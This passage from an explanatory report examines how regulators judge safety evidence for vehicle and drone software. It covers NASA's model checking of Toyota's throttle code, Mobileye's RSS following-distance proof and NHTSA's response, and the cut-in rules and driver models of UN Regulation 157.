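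Under Part 108, the committees that write the standards would largely decide how much a proof counts, subject to the FAA's acceptance. For the M2, the FAA and the manufacturer agreed on the evidence for that one design. If an accepted standard allowed proof in place of some tests, every manufacturer that used the standard could benefit. If the standard described only tests, a manufacturer would have to get another method accepted before it could rely on a proof. A run-time assurance standard such as F3269 could help because it gives developers a small component to verify, but the FAA would have to accept it for this purpose.

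Part 108 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The FAA missed a 1 February deadline set by presidential order, according to DroneXL (2026). It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline.

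The main dispute has been about right of way, not software. The proposal would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, and the FAA reopened public comments on this part in January 2026. The final text was not public when the FAA sent the rule for review, so the requirements for manufacturers may also have changed.

### Europe's approach: stronger evidence for riskier flights

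European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for many drone flights that are too risky for the simplest rules. An international group of aviation authorities developed it, and EASA's guidance accepts it as a means of compliance. The SORA leads to approval of a particular operation, whereas a type certificate approves a design.

The operator first assesses the danger to people on the ground, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on who is below. The operator then assesses the chance of meeting other aircraft. Precautions can lower the initial scores. The result is a level from I to VI, which determines the safety objectives the operator must meet and how strong the evidence for each must be.

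An operator can simply declare that it has met an objective that needs only low assurance. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, such as test results, and high assurance also requires a competent third party to check the claim. A light drone flying over farmland might therefore need little more than declarations, while a heavy one flying over a city would need independently checked evidence about its design.

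For a riskier operation, the FAA's route mainly requires more flight hours, while the SORA can also require a different kind of evidence and change who examines it. EASA asked the FAA how the two approaches fitted together, but the FAA declined to compare them because the SORA is used to approve operations and its own route is used to approve designs.

The SORA does not require formal verification at any level either, but it makes formal verification easier to use as evidence. An operator who has to support a claim about a geofence could offer a proof that a third party can recheck by computer, with flight tests to support the proof's assumptions about wind, sensors and braking.

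## Toyota's throttle software under NASA's model checker

Drone makers need the FAA's approval before they start deliveries, but American carmakers certify their own cars, so the government often examines a car's software only after something has gone wrong. In 2010, after reports of Toyotas accelerating on their own, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA whether faulty electronics could be the cause. NASA's study included model checking of parts of the throttle software. The cars had human drivers, so the case is relevant to automated driving only as a precedent for evidence about vehicle software.

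### Why NHTSA asked NASA

In older cars, a mechanical linkage connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls how much air enters the engine. Toyota replaced this linkage with electronics in the 2002 Camry. Two sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer calculates how far to open the throttle, and a motor moves it.

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled nearly eight million US vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. At hearings in February 2010, members of Congress asked NHTSA to find out whether electronics or software might also be to blame. NHTSA turned to NASA for expertise in computer-controlled systems, software and electromagnetic interference.

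Road tests could not settle whether electronic faults caused unintended acceleration. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) puts the rate of reported cases at about one in 1.4 billion miles. Toyota's system tests between 2005 and 2010 covered 35 million miles. Even if an electronic fault had caused every reported case, those tests would have had only about a 2.5% chance of producing one. The reports were also a poor measure of the true rate, because their number rose with publicity.

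### Static analysis, simulation and hardware tests

The team concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, a model with a consistently high rate of complaints. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the software appendix to the main report, lists 256,647 lines of C without comments in the car's engine-control program, plus 39,564 in header files. At the pace of the Darlington inspection, the main source files alone would have taken nearly 350 person-years, but NASA's software study lasted four months.

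The team started with three static analysis tools and a strict compiler. The tools produced thousands of warnings, with little overlap between one tool's warnings and another's. One tool found code that put 17 bytes of data into a space meant for 16, but the team confirmed that this was harmless. The engineers reviewed the warnings and found none that could lead to unintended acceleration.

They also built simulations of the pedal, cruise control and idle-speed functions, and ran them through driving scenarios that included sensor faults. The results helped the hardware team decide what to test on real cars. The engineers based most of these simulations on Toyota's specifications and explanations, so a simulation could be wrong wherever the code differed from what Toyota had described. They eventually compiled the source code for use in the simulations, but too late to include it in the model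 they used for testing.

For the hardware tests, NHTSA supplied six Camrys whose owners had complained. Engineers exposed them to radio waves much stronger than certification usually requires. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none of the radio tests opened a throttle.

The team did find that two electrical faults in the pedal circuit could open the throttle by imitating the signals of a pressed pedal, if they had precise resistances and occurred in the right sequence. A tiny crystal of tin had caused one such fault in a complainant's pedal. The second fault was hypothetical, and warranty records did not show the pattern of error codes that NASA would have expected if such faults were common. A proof about the software would not have ruled out this failure, because the program would have responded correctly to a false signal.

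### Six small models instead of one large one

The model checker was Spin, whose creator, Gerard Holzmann, was on the team. Ideally, the engineers would have modelled the complete throttle system and checked that the throttle is never wide open unless the driver has fully pressed the accelerator. This would have required a realistic model of everything in the car that affects the software, which Toyota did not have and the team did not have time to build.

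Instead, the engineers made six smaller models of the parts they thought most likely to contribute to unintended acceleration. These were some of the main properties they checked:

| Part | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Locks on shared data | Two tasks never enter a locked section at once | Verified |
| Learning the pedal's rest position | The calculated position is zero when the pedal is at rest | Inconclusive |
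| Sensor readings | The software never confuses 10-bit and 12-bit readings | True only if tasks finish on time |
| Motor drive chip | The throttle never stays wide open forever unless the inputs demand it | Verified |
| Gear and brake-light switches | The recorded position never stays wrong forever | Verified |
| Pulses to the throttle motor | The throttle never stays wide open forever without a full-power command | Verified |
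| Pulses to the throttle motor | The software never commands a short circuit | False if a task runs late |

Through the failed short-circuit property, model checking revealed an error that required a delay Toyota's engineers at first did not think credible. They then took measurements and found that delays did occur. NASA concluded that the hardware would block the short circuit anyway. The published report blacks out the lengths of the delays, so an outside reader can't judge how much margin the design had.

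The verification showed that the locks on shared data worked where programmers had used them, but not that programmers had used them everywhere they were needed. The code used this kind of lock 865 times and had 11,528 shared variables whose values could change. Not every variable needed a lock, and Toyota said its staff had checked access to the variables by hand. The NASA team inspected a small random sample and found no discrepancies.

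Because of the word "forever", a throttle that stuck wide open for 30 seconds and then closed would satisfy the two throttle properties in the table. Drivers typically described acceleration that lasted seconds to minutes and then stopped.

The inconclusive result concerned the software that learns which sensor voltage means the driver has released the pedal. If this voltage suddenly changes by too much, the software keeps using the old value. It could then treat a released pedal as pressed by 5 degrees, about 13% of its range. The model checker found that this could happen, but the engineers did not trust their model of the car enough to draw a conclusion. Toyota's own tests of this code used about 35 changing inputs, and modelling them accurately could have taken months. The engineers instead used the result to design tests on real cars.

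### What the team could not examine

Some timing questions also remained open. The team used a tool to calculate the longest time that individual functions could take, but checked only a sample of functions. Every result was less than 10% of the time available, but the tool could not analyse many tasks running together.

It also could not handle recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions. Each call uses part of a reserved area of memory called the stack, and too many calls can overflow it and corrupt other data. Toyota's own tool had estimated that the program needed at most 1,688 bytes of stack, not counting recursion, so Toyota reserved 4,096. NASA traced one recursive path but did not analyse others.

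The team did not get the main processor's complete program running on a development system until late in the study, so it could report only intermediate results from this work. It also did not test enough sudden computer resets to establish how the car would behave during them.

### From "not found" to "there is no cause"

With the tools it used, NASA found no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration on its own. Its testing and analysis also did not show that the electronics were a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported. NASA cautioned that this did not rule out the electronics as a cause, that the absence of proof against Toyota's system "does not vindicate the system", and that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove such a complex system free of errors.

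NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) went further, concluding that the system had no design or implementation flaws that could reasonably be expected to cause the large throttle openings in the complaints. Besides NASA's software study, NHTSA relied on its own inspections of vehicles after alleged incidents, including data from crash recorders. These indicated that drivers had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, except in one case of a trapped pedal.

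Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was firmer still when he announced the results in February 2011, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The announcement, since reposted by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019), also quoted NASA's Michael Kirsch, who said only that NASA had found no evidence of such a cause.

Newspaper readers saw the shorter version first. The Associated Press ran Thomas (2011) under the headline *Government finds no electronic flaws in Toyotas*, which described a failure to find a fault. The Los Angeles Times turned that into a finding that electronics were not responsible in its headline, *Sudden acceleration in Toyota vehicles not an electronic issue, U.S. study finds*.

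Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the software contains a dangerous fault, and that a study would find such a fault half the time. If the study finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11%. If a study that would find the fault 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. It reaches zero only if the study could not have missed the fault. NASA did not estimate how likely its study was to find a fault, and its list of unfinished work gave good reasons not to assume it was certain to find one.

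In a critique published that May, the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

### The evidence in Bookout v. Toyota

Software experts for people suing Toyota later got more time with the code. In September 2007 a 2005 Camry driven by Jean Bookout had crashed in Oklahoma, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in October 2013, the plaintiffs called Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software. Barr's team had studied Toyota's code for about 18 months and also examined the program on a second chip that monitored the main processor.

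Barr told the jury that the software was defective and could cause unintended acceleration. The program divided its work among about two dozen tasks, one of which calculated the throttle command and ran several of the safety checks. Barr testified that a change to a single bit of memory could stop this task while the rest of the program kept running. The throttle could then stay open, and the watchdog, a timer meant to restart a malfunctioning computer, might not detect the problem. When engineers deliberately stopped the task in vehicle tests, the driver lost control of the throttle.

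None of NASA's six Spin models included memory corruption of this kind. NASA had written that it could not demonstrate corruption of the software's internal data, and had described hardware that corrected single-bit memory errors. According to Barr, the 2005 Camry lacked this hardware. A proof or simulation that assumed memory errors would be corrected could therefore have been valid but not applied to that car.

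Barr also disputed Toyota's stack estimate. Toyota's tool had calculated that the software used 1,688 bytes, or 41% of the space available. Barr put the figure at 94%, before counting recursion. That would have left far less room for the calls that neither Toyota's tool nor NASA's could analyse.

This evidence showed more about what the software could do than about what had happened in Oklahoma. The engineers had stopped the task on purpose, so their tests did not show how often it would stop in normal driving. A fault of this kind could also disappear when the computer restarted, leaving nothing for investigators to find. Barr had to argue that a software failure had more likely than not caused the crash, the standard of proof in a civil trial.

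Toyota denied that its software was responsible. Its lawyers argued that Bookout had probably pressed the accelerator by mistake, the same explanation NHTSA had given for many other incidents. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict but settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The verdict decided liability for one crash and did not bind NHTSA.

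### No requirement for formal analysis

NHTSA did not require formal analysis after the NASA study, and the federal safety standards still do not. NASA had recommended that the agency consider the controls that the rail, aerospace, military and medical industries use for safety-critical functions. NHTSA agreed to consider them in its research on electronic control systems, along with NASA's observations on how to design and validate software.

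NHTSA said it would consider rules on brake override, keyless ignition and crash recorders. Brake override gives the brake pedal priority over the accelerator. It could help whether a floor mat, a sensor or a software fault caused the unintended acceleration, and a regulator can test it on a track without reading the code. But if the override runs on the same computer as the throttle control, one fault could disable both, and a few successful stops on a track would not rule that out.

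## Mobileye's mathematical safety rules and the US road-safety agency

NASA's engineers searched Toyota's software for faults, but a self-driving car can crash without a fault if its software makes it follow too closely or pull out too soon. In 2017 Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel bought that year, published mathematical rules meant to prevent such driving. The company wanted regulators to help set the numbers in the rules. NHTSA discussed the idea in 2020 but has not adopted it.

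### Why Mobileye wanted a proof

Mobileye called its rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimated that human driving results in about one death per million hours. They thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, or one death per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, that is 30 billion miles, far too many to drive again after every software update.

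They did not think simulation could fill the gap, because a simulator has to imitate how people react to the car. Engineers might confirm that a simulator predicts the crash rate of one version of the software, but the next version might behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way nobody had modelled. Developers could also tune a car to pass test scenarios without making it safer elsewhere.

### What the rules promise

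RSS turns five common-sense duties into mathematics. A driver must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way when somebody else fails to give it. The driver must also take care where the view is limited and avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another. These duties are modelled on the duty of care in civil law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others.

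Mobileye claimed that a car following its rules would never cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everyone followed them. A car that followed the rules could still be hit, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid another car that swerves into it.

The promise therefore depends on how the rules assign responsibility. Suppose a pedestrian waiting at a red signal steps into the road when an approaching car is already too close to stop. Under RSS the car may approach the crossing at normal speed and is not responsible for hitting the pedestrian, but a regulator that counts deaths would still include this one if the pedestrian died.

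### The following distance

The first duty gives the simplest formula. The worst case that RSS considers is that the car ahead brakes hard, while the car behind speeds up for a moment before it responds and then brakes more gently. The gap must be at least

d = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the follower's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, t is the response time and a is the follower's greatest acceleration during that time. The follower then brakes at b or harder, and the car ahead brakes at no more than B. The first three terms are the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping.

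Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), the response takes one second, the follower may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared in that second, and the car ahead can brake at 8. If the follower brakes at 4, the gap in metres is

30 + 1.5 + 136.1 − 56.3 = 111.

If the follower brakes at 6, the third term falls to 90.8 and the gap is only 66 metres.

The proof that this distance is enough covers a whole journey by repeating one step. Two cars cannot touch without first coming closer than the safe distance. As soon as they do, the follower must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula already allows for this response and for the hardest braking expected from the car ahead, so the cars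 do not touch in the meantime. A follower that has stopped may not set off until the gap is safe. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small again.

On a busy road, the rules treat cars in pairs. Each nearby car sets an upper limit on how fast the automated car may accelerate, and the software obeys the lowest limit. Mobileye chose the rules so that these limits would not conflict. If the rules had also required drivers to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, a car could have had to accelerate and brake at once, and the proof would have failed. Mobileye extended the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians.

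Other researchers thought the rules needed a more formal treatment. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that Mobileye had written them as equations of motion rather than in a formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supplied a computer-checked proof for movement along a lane, using KeYmaera X, the successor to the theorem prover used on ACAS X. The researchers also translated the model into Python in a way that preserved the proof, and ran the code in simulation to see how well the simulated cars matched the model.

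### Who chooses the numbers

The proof takes the braking figures as given, so it is equally valid for a gap of 111 metres and a gap of 66. The table shows how much the results depend on those figures, using the speeds and response from the example. The last column assumes that every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the required gap.

| Hardest braking expected ahead | Braking the follower guarantees | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
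|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 111 m | about 930 |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 66 m | about 1,520 |
| 10 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 77 m | about 1,310 |
| No limit (stops dead) | 6 m/s² | 122 m | about 850 |

If a car keeps the 66-metre gap but the road is so wet that it can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car ahead at about 43 miles per hour. If its own brakes perform as assumed but the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², it hits that car at about 26 miles per hour. Neither crash would disprove the theorem, because in each case one of the cars brakes at a rate outside the theorem's assumptions.

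A regulator could avoid both crashes by requiring the most cautious figures, but automated cars would then hold up traffic, and human drivers would keep moving into the gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off and argued that regulation should set the figures, because the figures determine what each driver may assume about the others. They could differ for wet or icy roads, and for human and automated drivers.

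Mobileye's offer left the hardest part of the safety decision to the regulator. To choose between 4 and 6, officials would need braking tests, crash records and a judgment about how much delay the public would accept. European researchers have since tested the same formula against other models of careful driving.

### What the car cannot see, and what other drivers do

The formula also assumes that the car measures its surroundings correctly. If the car ahead is travelling at 27 metres per second and the sensors report 30, an automated car using the second row of the table will leave 66 metres when it needs 77.

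Mobileye replied that developers can test sensing much more easily than driving decisions, because they can run the sensing software on recorded journeys for which they know the right answers. Changes to the driving software alter what the sensors detect only slightly, and Mobileye thought developers could allow for this by adding altered data. It also proposed that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect every object. With this design, it said, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support a target of one death in a billion hours.

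A simplified calculation shows how such a large reduction in testing is possible. If each of two subsystems makes a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will err in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the formula for failure-free trials, each subsystem would need about 95,000 hours without an error to support the rate of one in 32,000.

But the saving disappears if the subsystems tend to fail together. If one error in 100 has a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray, they will fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times as often as the target allows. For this reason, the advisers to Britain's nuclear safety committee had rejected claims that two software systems were completely independent. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites later work that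 builds uncertain perception into the rules.

No sensor can detect some hazards, such as a child behind a parked car. A car programmed to assume the worst about every hidden space would have to drive very slowly down most residential streets. The rule on limited visibility therefore needs further assumptions, such as how fast somebody might run out, and setting these takes the same kind of judgement as setting the braking figures.

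Mobileye relied on the fifth duty to deal with drivers who break the rules. If another car drifts into its lane and keeps coming, the automated car must brake or move aside if it can do so without endangering anyone else. It plans this move by assuming that the other driver will carry on as before. If the driver swerves back at the wrong moment, the cars may still collide. Such a crash would not invalidate the proof, which shows only that a car that follows the rules does not cause crashes.

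RSS also assumes that the car's computers and brakes work, so it would not have dealt with a fault like the stopped task that Barr described in the Camry.

### How NHTSA presented the models

In December 2020 NHTSA asked for comments on a possible safety framework for automated driving. It used an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step in which a US agency asks questions without imposing requirements. NHTSA (2020) divided the driving task into sensing, perception, planning and control, and described Mobileye's RSS as one of several outside efforts that might help to assess these functions.

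NHTSA also described the Safety Force Field, from the chipmaker Nvidia, as a computational method for assessing, in simulation, whether an automated car is monitoring its surroundings and avoiding unacceptable actions. Like RSS, it sets a driving policy. The software predicts what other road users will do and looks for actions that would not create or contribute to an unsafe situation. NHTSA's summary of RSS put more emphasis on explicit rules about distance and right of way.

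The agency was also developing its own measure, the Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric. At each moment, it calculates whether a crash could follow if the automated car made its best possible choices and everybody else made their worst. NHTSA's metric therefore assumes worse behavior from others than RSS does, since RSS requires drivers to prepare only for reasonable mistakes. But researchers designed the metric to measure risk, not to guide a car's driving.

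NHTSA suggested that a future federal standard might require cars to follow a defensive driving model similar to these three within their operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds for which the developer designed the system). It offered this as an example for comment and said it was not proposing any particular approach. It wrote that such a model could reduce some risks but not all, and that much would depend on how well a developer implemented it. In a footnote, NHTSA cited Mobileye's paper for the idea that a car might indirectly satisfy the law against reckless driving by always keeping a safe distance, which could increase in rain or darkness.

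A standard of this kind would have to be practicable and objective, as the law requires of all vehicle safety standards. A standard is objective if repeating a test under the same conditions gives the same result. A following distance meets that condition well because a tester can drive a lead car at a set speed and measure the gap. A manufacturer may certify its cars by any reasonable means, including a proof, but NHTSA would check the cars with its own test procedures.

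NHTSA also had a reason from its past to be careful. It had once required much shorter stopping distances for trucks and buses with air brakes, which in effect forced manufacturers to fit antilock devices that proved unreliable. Some trucks lost their brakes entirely, and in 1978 an appeals court struck down the requirements. In 2020 the agency thought a standard for automated driving would be premature, partly because it could not yet buy a finished automated car to test.

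In Question 11 of the notice, the agency asked the public which rule-based and statistical methods were best suited to assessing an automated car. It described rule-based methods as testing vehicles against a comprehensive set of rules that define safe driving, and statistical methods as estimating safety from millions of miles on the road. It also asked how much evidence and argument a reliable demonstration of safety would need. The agency considered guidance that would encourage manufacturers to write safety cases, and perhaps to disclose them.

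### What the respondents wanted

Intel (2021) asked for a framework that included "formal models to transparently define what constitutes safe driving". It presented this proposal as technology-neutral, although its subsidiary Mobileye had written one of the best-known models of this kind.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021) was more cautious. Its members made nearly 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, and also included Intel. It advised NHTSA not to consider standards based on "risk-minimizing behavior" until researchers understood the concept better. On Question 11, it said only that statistical methods could, after further research, be useful as part of a broader approach.

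The carmakers wanted any future test to cover the whole vehicle. They argued that if a car completes a route safely, its sensing and planning must have worked, so NHTSA need not regulate them separately. This would leave little place in a standard for RSS, which is a rule about planning. The carmakers also argued that it would be inappropriate to choose test scenarios at random from the conditions a car is designed for. But as Mobileye had pointed out in 2017, a manufacturer that knows every test in advance can tune its car to pass.

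The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot regulate carmakers, disagreed with NHTSA's starting point. NTSB (2021) wrote that the four functions were necessary but not sufficient. It wanted minimum standards for automatic emergency braking and other collision-avoidance equipment on all new vehicles. It also wanted NHTSA to require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary, and to evaluate them.

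Its investigations gave it reasons to distrust assurances on paper. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian after the company switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. In Las Vegas, the operator of an automated shuttle had told NHTSA that its attendants could always take control, but during a minor crash on the first day, the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller. A proof about the driving rules would not have corrected either problem.

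The Center for Auto Safety (2021), a consumer group, called the focus on core functions a diversion. It asked for binding standards that would at least ensure that automated cars were no more harmful than existing traffic. Until these were ready, it wanted developers to submit safety cases and pass through "gates". At each gate, an independent reviewer would decide whether the car could operate in a wider range of conditions, much as a learner driver progresses to a full licence. The group thought recalls were no substitute because they come after the failure.

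SAFE, an energy-security group, was closer to the industry's position. It thought NHTSA could shape safety standards but should not tell companies how to meet them. The carmakers and the Center for Auto Safety disagreed about whether rules should be binding, but neither asked NHTSA to write a formula for driving. Both wanted it to judge the car's overall performance and let developers decide how each part contributed.

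### IEEE 2846: the assumptions without the formula

The mathematical approach made more progress in a standards committee. Intel had pointed NHTSA to IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions behind safety models for automated vehicles. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published it in 2022.

The standard sets out the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour by other road users that a safety model must account for, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. It does not require RSS or any other formula, or set values for these behaviours. One developer could use RSS and assume the car ahead brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared, while another could use a different model and assume 10.

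This was a practical compromise for competing companies, which did not have to adopt Mobileye's model. It could also help an assessor compare developers by asking each one for the same list of assumptions. But two cars can both follow the standard while one keeps a much shorter distance than the other. Developers still make the decision that Mobileye had wanted regulators to make, unless a regulator sets the values separately.

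### From safety cases to driving tests

In December 2024 NHTSA made its next major proposal, AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for vehicles with automated driving systems. It did not contain a driving formula either. Companies that joined would accept more federal oversight, and independent assessors would examine their safety cases and how they managed safety.

A proof about following distance could have formed part of such a safety case. The developer would have had to support its braking figures with tests and its sensing claims with data, and the assessor could have challenged either. The Center for Auto Safety had wanted a similar independent review, but a company could avoid this one by not applying.

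By 2026 NHTSA was planning a rule on assessing the performance of automated driving systems, according to the federal rulemaking agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget. NHTSA would first seek comments, then identify "behavioral competencies" and assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. It would also choose measures to predict and track safety. The plan does not yet require anything of manufacturers.

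Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the agency aimed to finish the requirements before the end of President Trump's term. He wanted a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". A repeatable test can give that certainty about compliance, but not about how the vehicle will behave in situations outside the test.

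Recent failures help explain the interest in specific skills. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and NHTSA had told the industry to keep its vehicles out of the way of emergency crews. A following-distance rule would not catch most of these errors. A car can keep a safe gap from every vehicle around it and still pass a stopped school bus illegally because it has not recognised that it must stop.

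At the same time, the government is removing requirements that assume a human driver. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promises to prioritise safety and cut red tape. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Morrison said the braking performance requirements would stay the same. Those requirements cover the brakes' ability to stop the car, but not whether the software applies them in time.

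## UN and European approval of automated driving

American regulators have let developers choose the numbers in their driving rules, but countries that approve vehicles before sale have had to specify some of those numbers themselves. In the European Union, Britain and Japan, among others, a manufacturer must get a government authority to approve each new type of vehicle. Many of these countries share technical regulations drawn up at the United Nations under a 1958 agreement, so one country's approval counts in the others.

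UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, was the first UN regulation to cover automated driving. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), applies to systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without the driver's input. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h and rose to 130 km/h in January 2023. The driver must take over when the system signals them to.

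### Which collisions are preventable

The regulation forbids the system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It counts a collision as preventable if a competent and careful human driver could avoid it.

The regulation sets numerical limits for some situations. At 60 km/h the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. It must also avoid hitting that vehicle even if the vehicle brakes as hard as it can. Mobileye had wanted regulators to choose figures like these, although above 60 km/h the regulation leaves the following distance to national traffic rules.

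Cut-ins, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead, are harder to deal with because the other driver decides how much room is left. The automated car must avoid the collision if

TTC > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35.

TTC is the time to collision in seconds, or the gap divided by the closing speed v in metres per second. The formula allows the car 0.35 seconds to react before braking at 6 metres per second squared. TTC is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The rule applies only if the other car holds a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

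An annex provides two models of a human driver as guidance for three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes suddenly, or the car ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle. Testers simulate the situation with one of the models controlling the car. If the simulated car crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable.

The driver in the first model waits for a clear sign of danger and then brakes hard, while the driver in the second, the fuzzy safety model, can brake gently in advance. "Fuzzy" means that the model grades danger from 0 to 1 instead of calling a gap safe or unsafe. Danger is 0 when comfortable braking would avoid a collision even if the other car braked hard, and 1 when the hardest braking would not avoid one. Between those points, danger rises in a straight line as the gap shrinks, and the driver brakes in proportion to it. A second score, based on how fast the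 gap is closing, makes the driver brake harder when a collision is near.

### One cut-in, judged three ways

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a car in the next lane is travelling at 20. The slower car is 23 metres ahead when it starts to move towards the automated car's lane at one metre per second. At that moment both cars are in the middle of their lanes, 0.8 metres from the marking between them. After 1.1 seconds, the slower car's tyre is 0.3 metres over the marking and the gap has shrunk to 12 metres.

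At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the formula gives a threshold of 10/12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds. The time to collision is 1.2 seconds, longer than the threshold, so the automated car must avoid the crash.

In the first driver model, the simulated driver notices a cut-in once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, which takes 0.375 seconds here. The driver then needs 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the braking takes another 0.6 seconds to reach about 7.6 metres per second squared. The fuzzy model also has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, but that time starts as soon as the other car moves sideways. At these speeds the fuzzy model rates any gap below about 71 metres as fully dangerous, so it brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more.

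| Rule | Braking starts after | Gap at that moment | Distance needed to match speeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | 1.45 s | 8.5 m | 8.3 m | Avoided |
| First driver model | 1.53 s | 7.8 m | 9.5 m | Collision |
| Fuzzy safety model | 0.75 s | 15.5 m | 14.1 m at most | Avoided |

In the first model, the driver is still closing at about 5 metres per second when the cars touch. The automated car must avoid this crash anyway, because the formula is a requirement and the models are guidance. The regulation's drafters expected an automated system to prevent some collisions that a human could not. But if the other car had braked while moving across, the formula would not have applied, and the verdict could have depended on which model the authority used.

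Regulation 157 uses mathematics to set the pass mark for a test, not to show that any car's software is correct. It takes two lines to prove that braking at 6 metres per second squared after 0.35 seconds is enough above the threshold, but that proof is about an idealised car. To prove something about a real car, a manufacturer would have to show that its program orders that braking in time whenever the measured gap and speeds call for it. The regulation does not require such a proof, which would not show that the sensors had detected the other car anyway. The authority checks both detection and braking by running the car on a track.

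### Checking the models against real drivers

If the pass mark is too low, a car can pass every test and still crash where a human driver would not have. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) checked for this at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. They compared the cut-in formula, the first driver model, Mobileye's RSS and their own fuzzy model.

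The first simulations covered cut-ins at speeds of up to 130 km/h, with 1,080 combinations of starting distance and sideways speed for each pair of speeds. The formula and the first model gave similar results because both brake only in an emergency. RSS and the fuzzy model braked in anticipation, so they also avoided crashes in which the other car started far ahead and drifted across slowly.

In one group of cases, the automated car crashed under RSS but not under the other three. The other car was only just ahead and moving across very slowly, so the automated car would have passed it before their paths met if it had kept its speed. RSS made it brake, so it was still in the way when the other car moved across.

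The models differed less in the other two situations. When the car ahead changed lane and revealed a stationary obstacle, all three models tested avoided every collision at 60 km/h but had a few at 110 km/h. Anticipation could not help because the driver could not see the obstacle beforehand.

Mattas and colleagues then used drone recordings of traffic on German motorways near Cologne. They selected the 99 most severe cut-ins, in which the time to collision fell to five seconds or less. All 99 were preventable, since none had ended in a crash. They also examined 243,897 pairs of cars that stayed in adjacent lanes, where a model had no cut-in to brake for.

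| Model | Real cut-ins wrongly called unpreventable (of 99) | Pairs in which the model braked with no cut-in (of 243,897) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | 14 | 0 |
| First driver model | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 0 | 15,782 |

An automated car could have crashed in 14 of these real situations without breaking the cut-in rule. The human drivers needed no special skill. None of them braked harder than 3 metres per second squared in the cases that the formula or the first model got wrong.

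In about 6% of pairs, the fuzzy model braked when no vehicle had cut in. It did so far more often than RSS, but its braking was mostly gentle, much like that of the real drivers, whereas RSS could only brake hard. The results depend partly on the settings. The fuzzy model's comfortable braking was set at 3 metres per second squared in this study, but the regulation uses 4.

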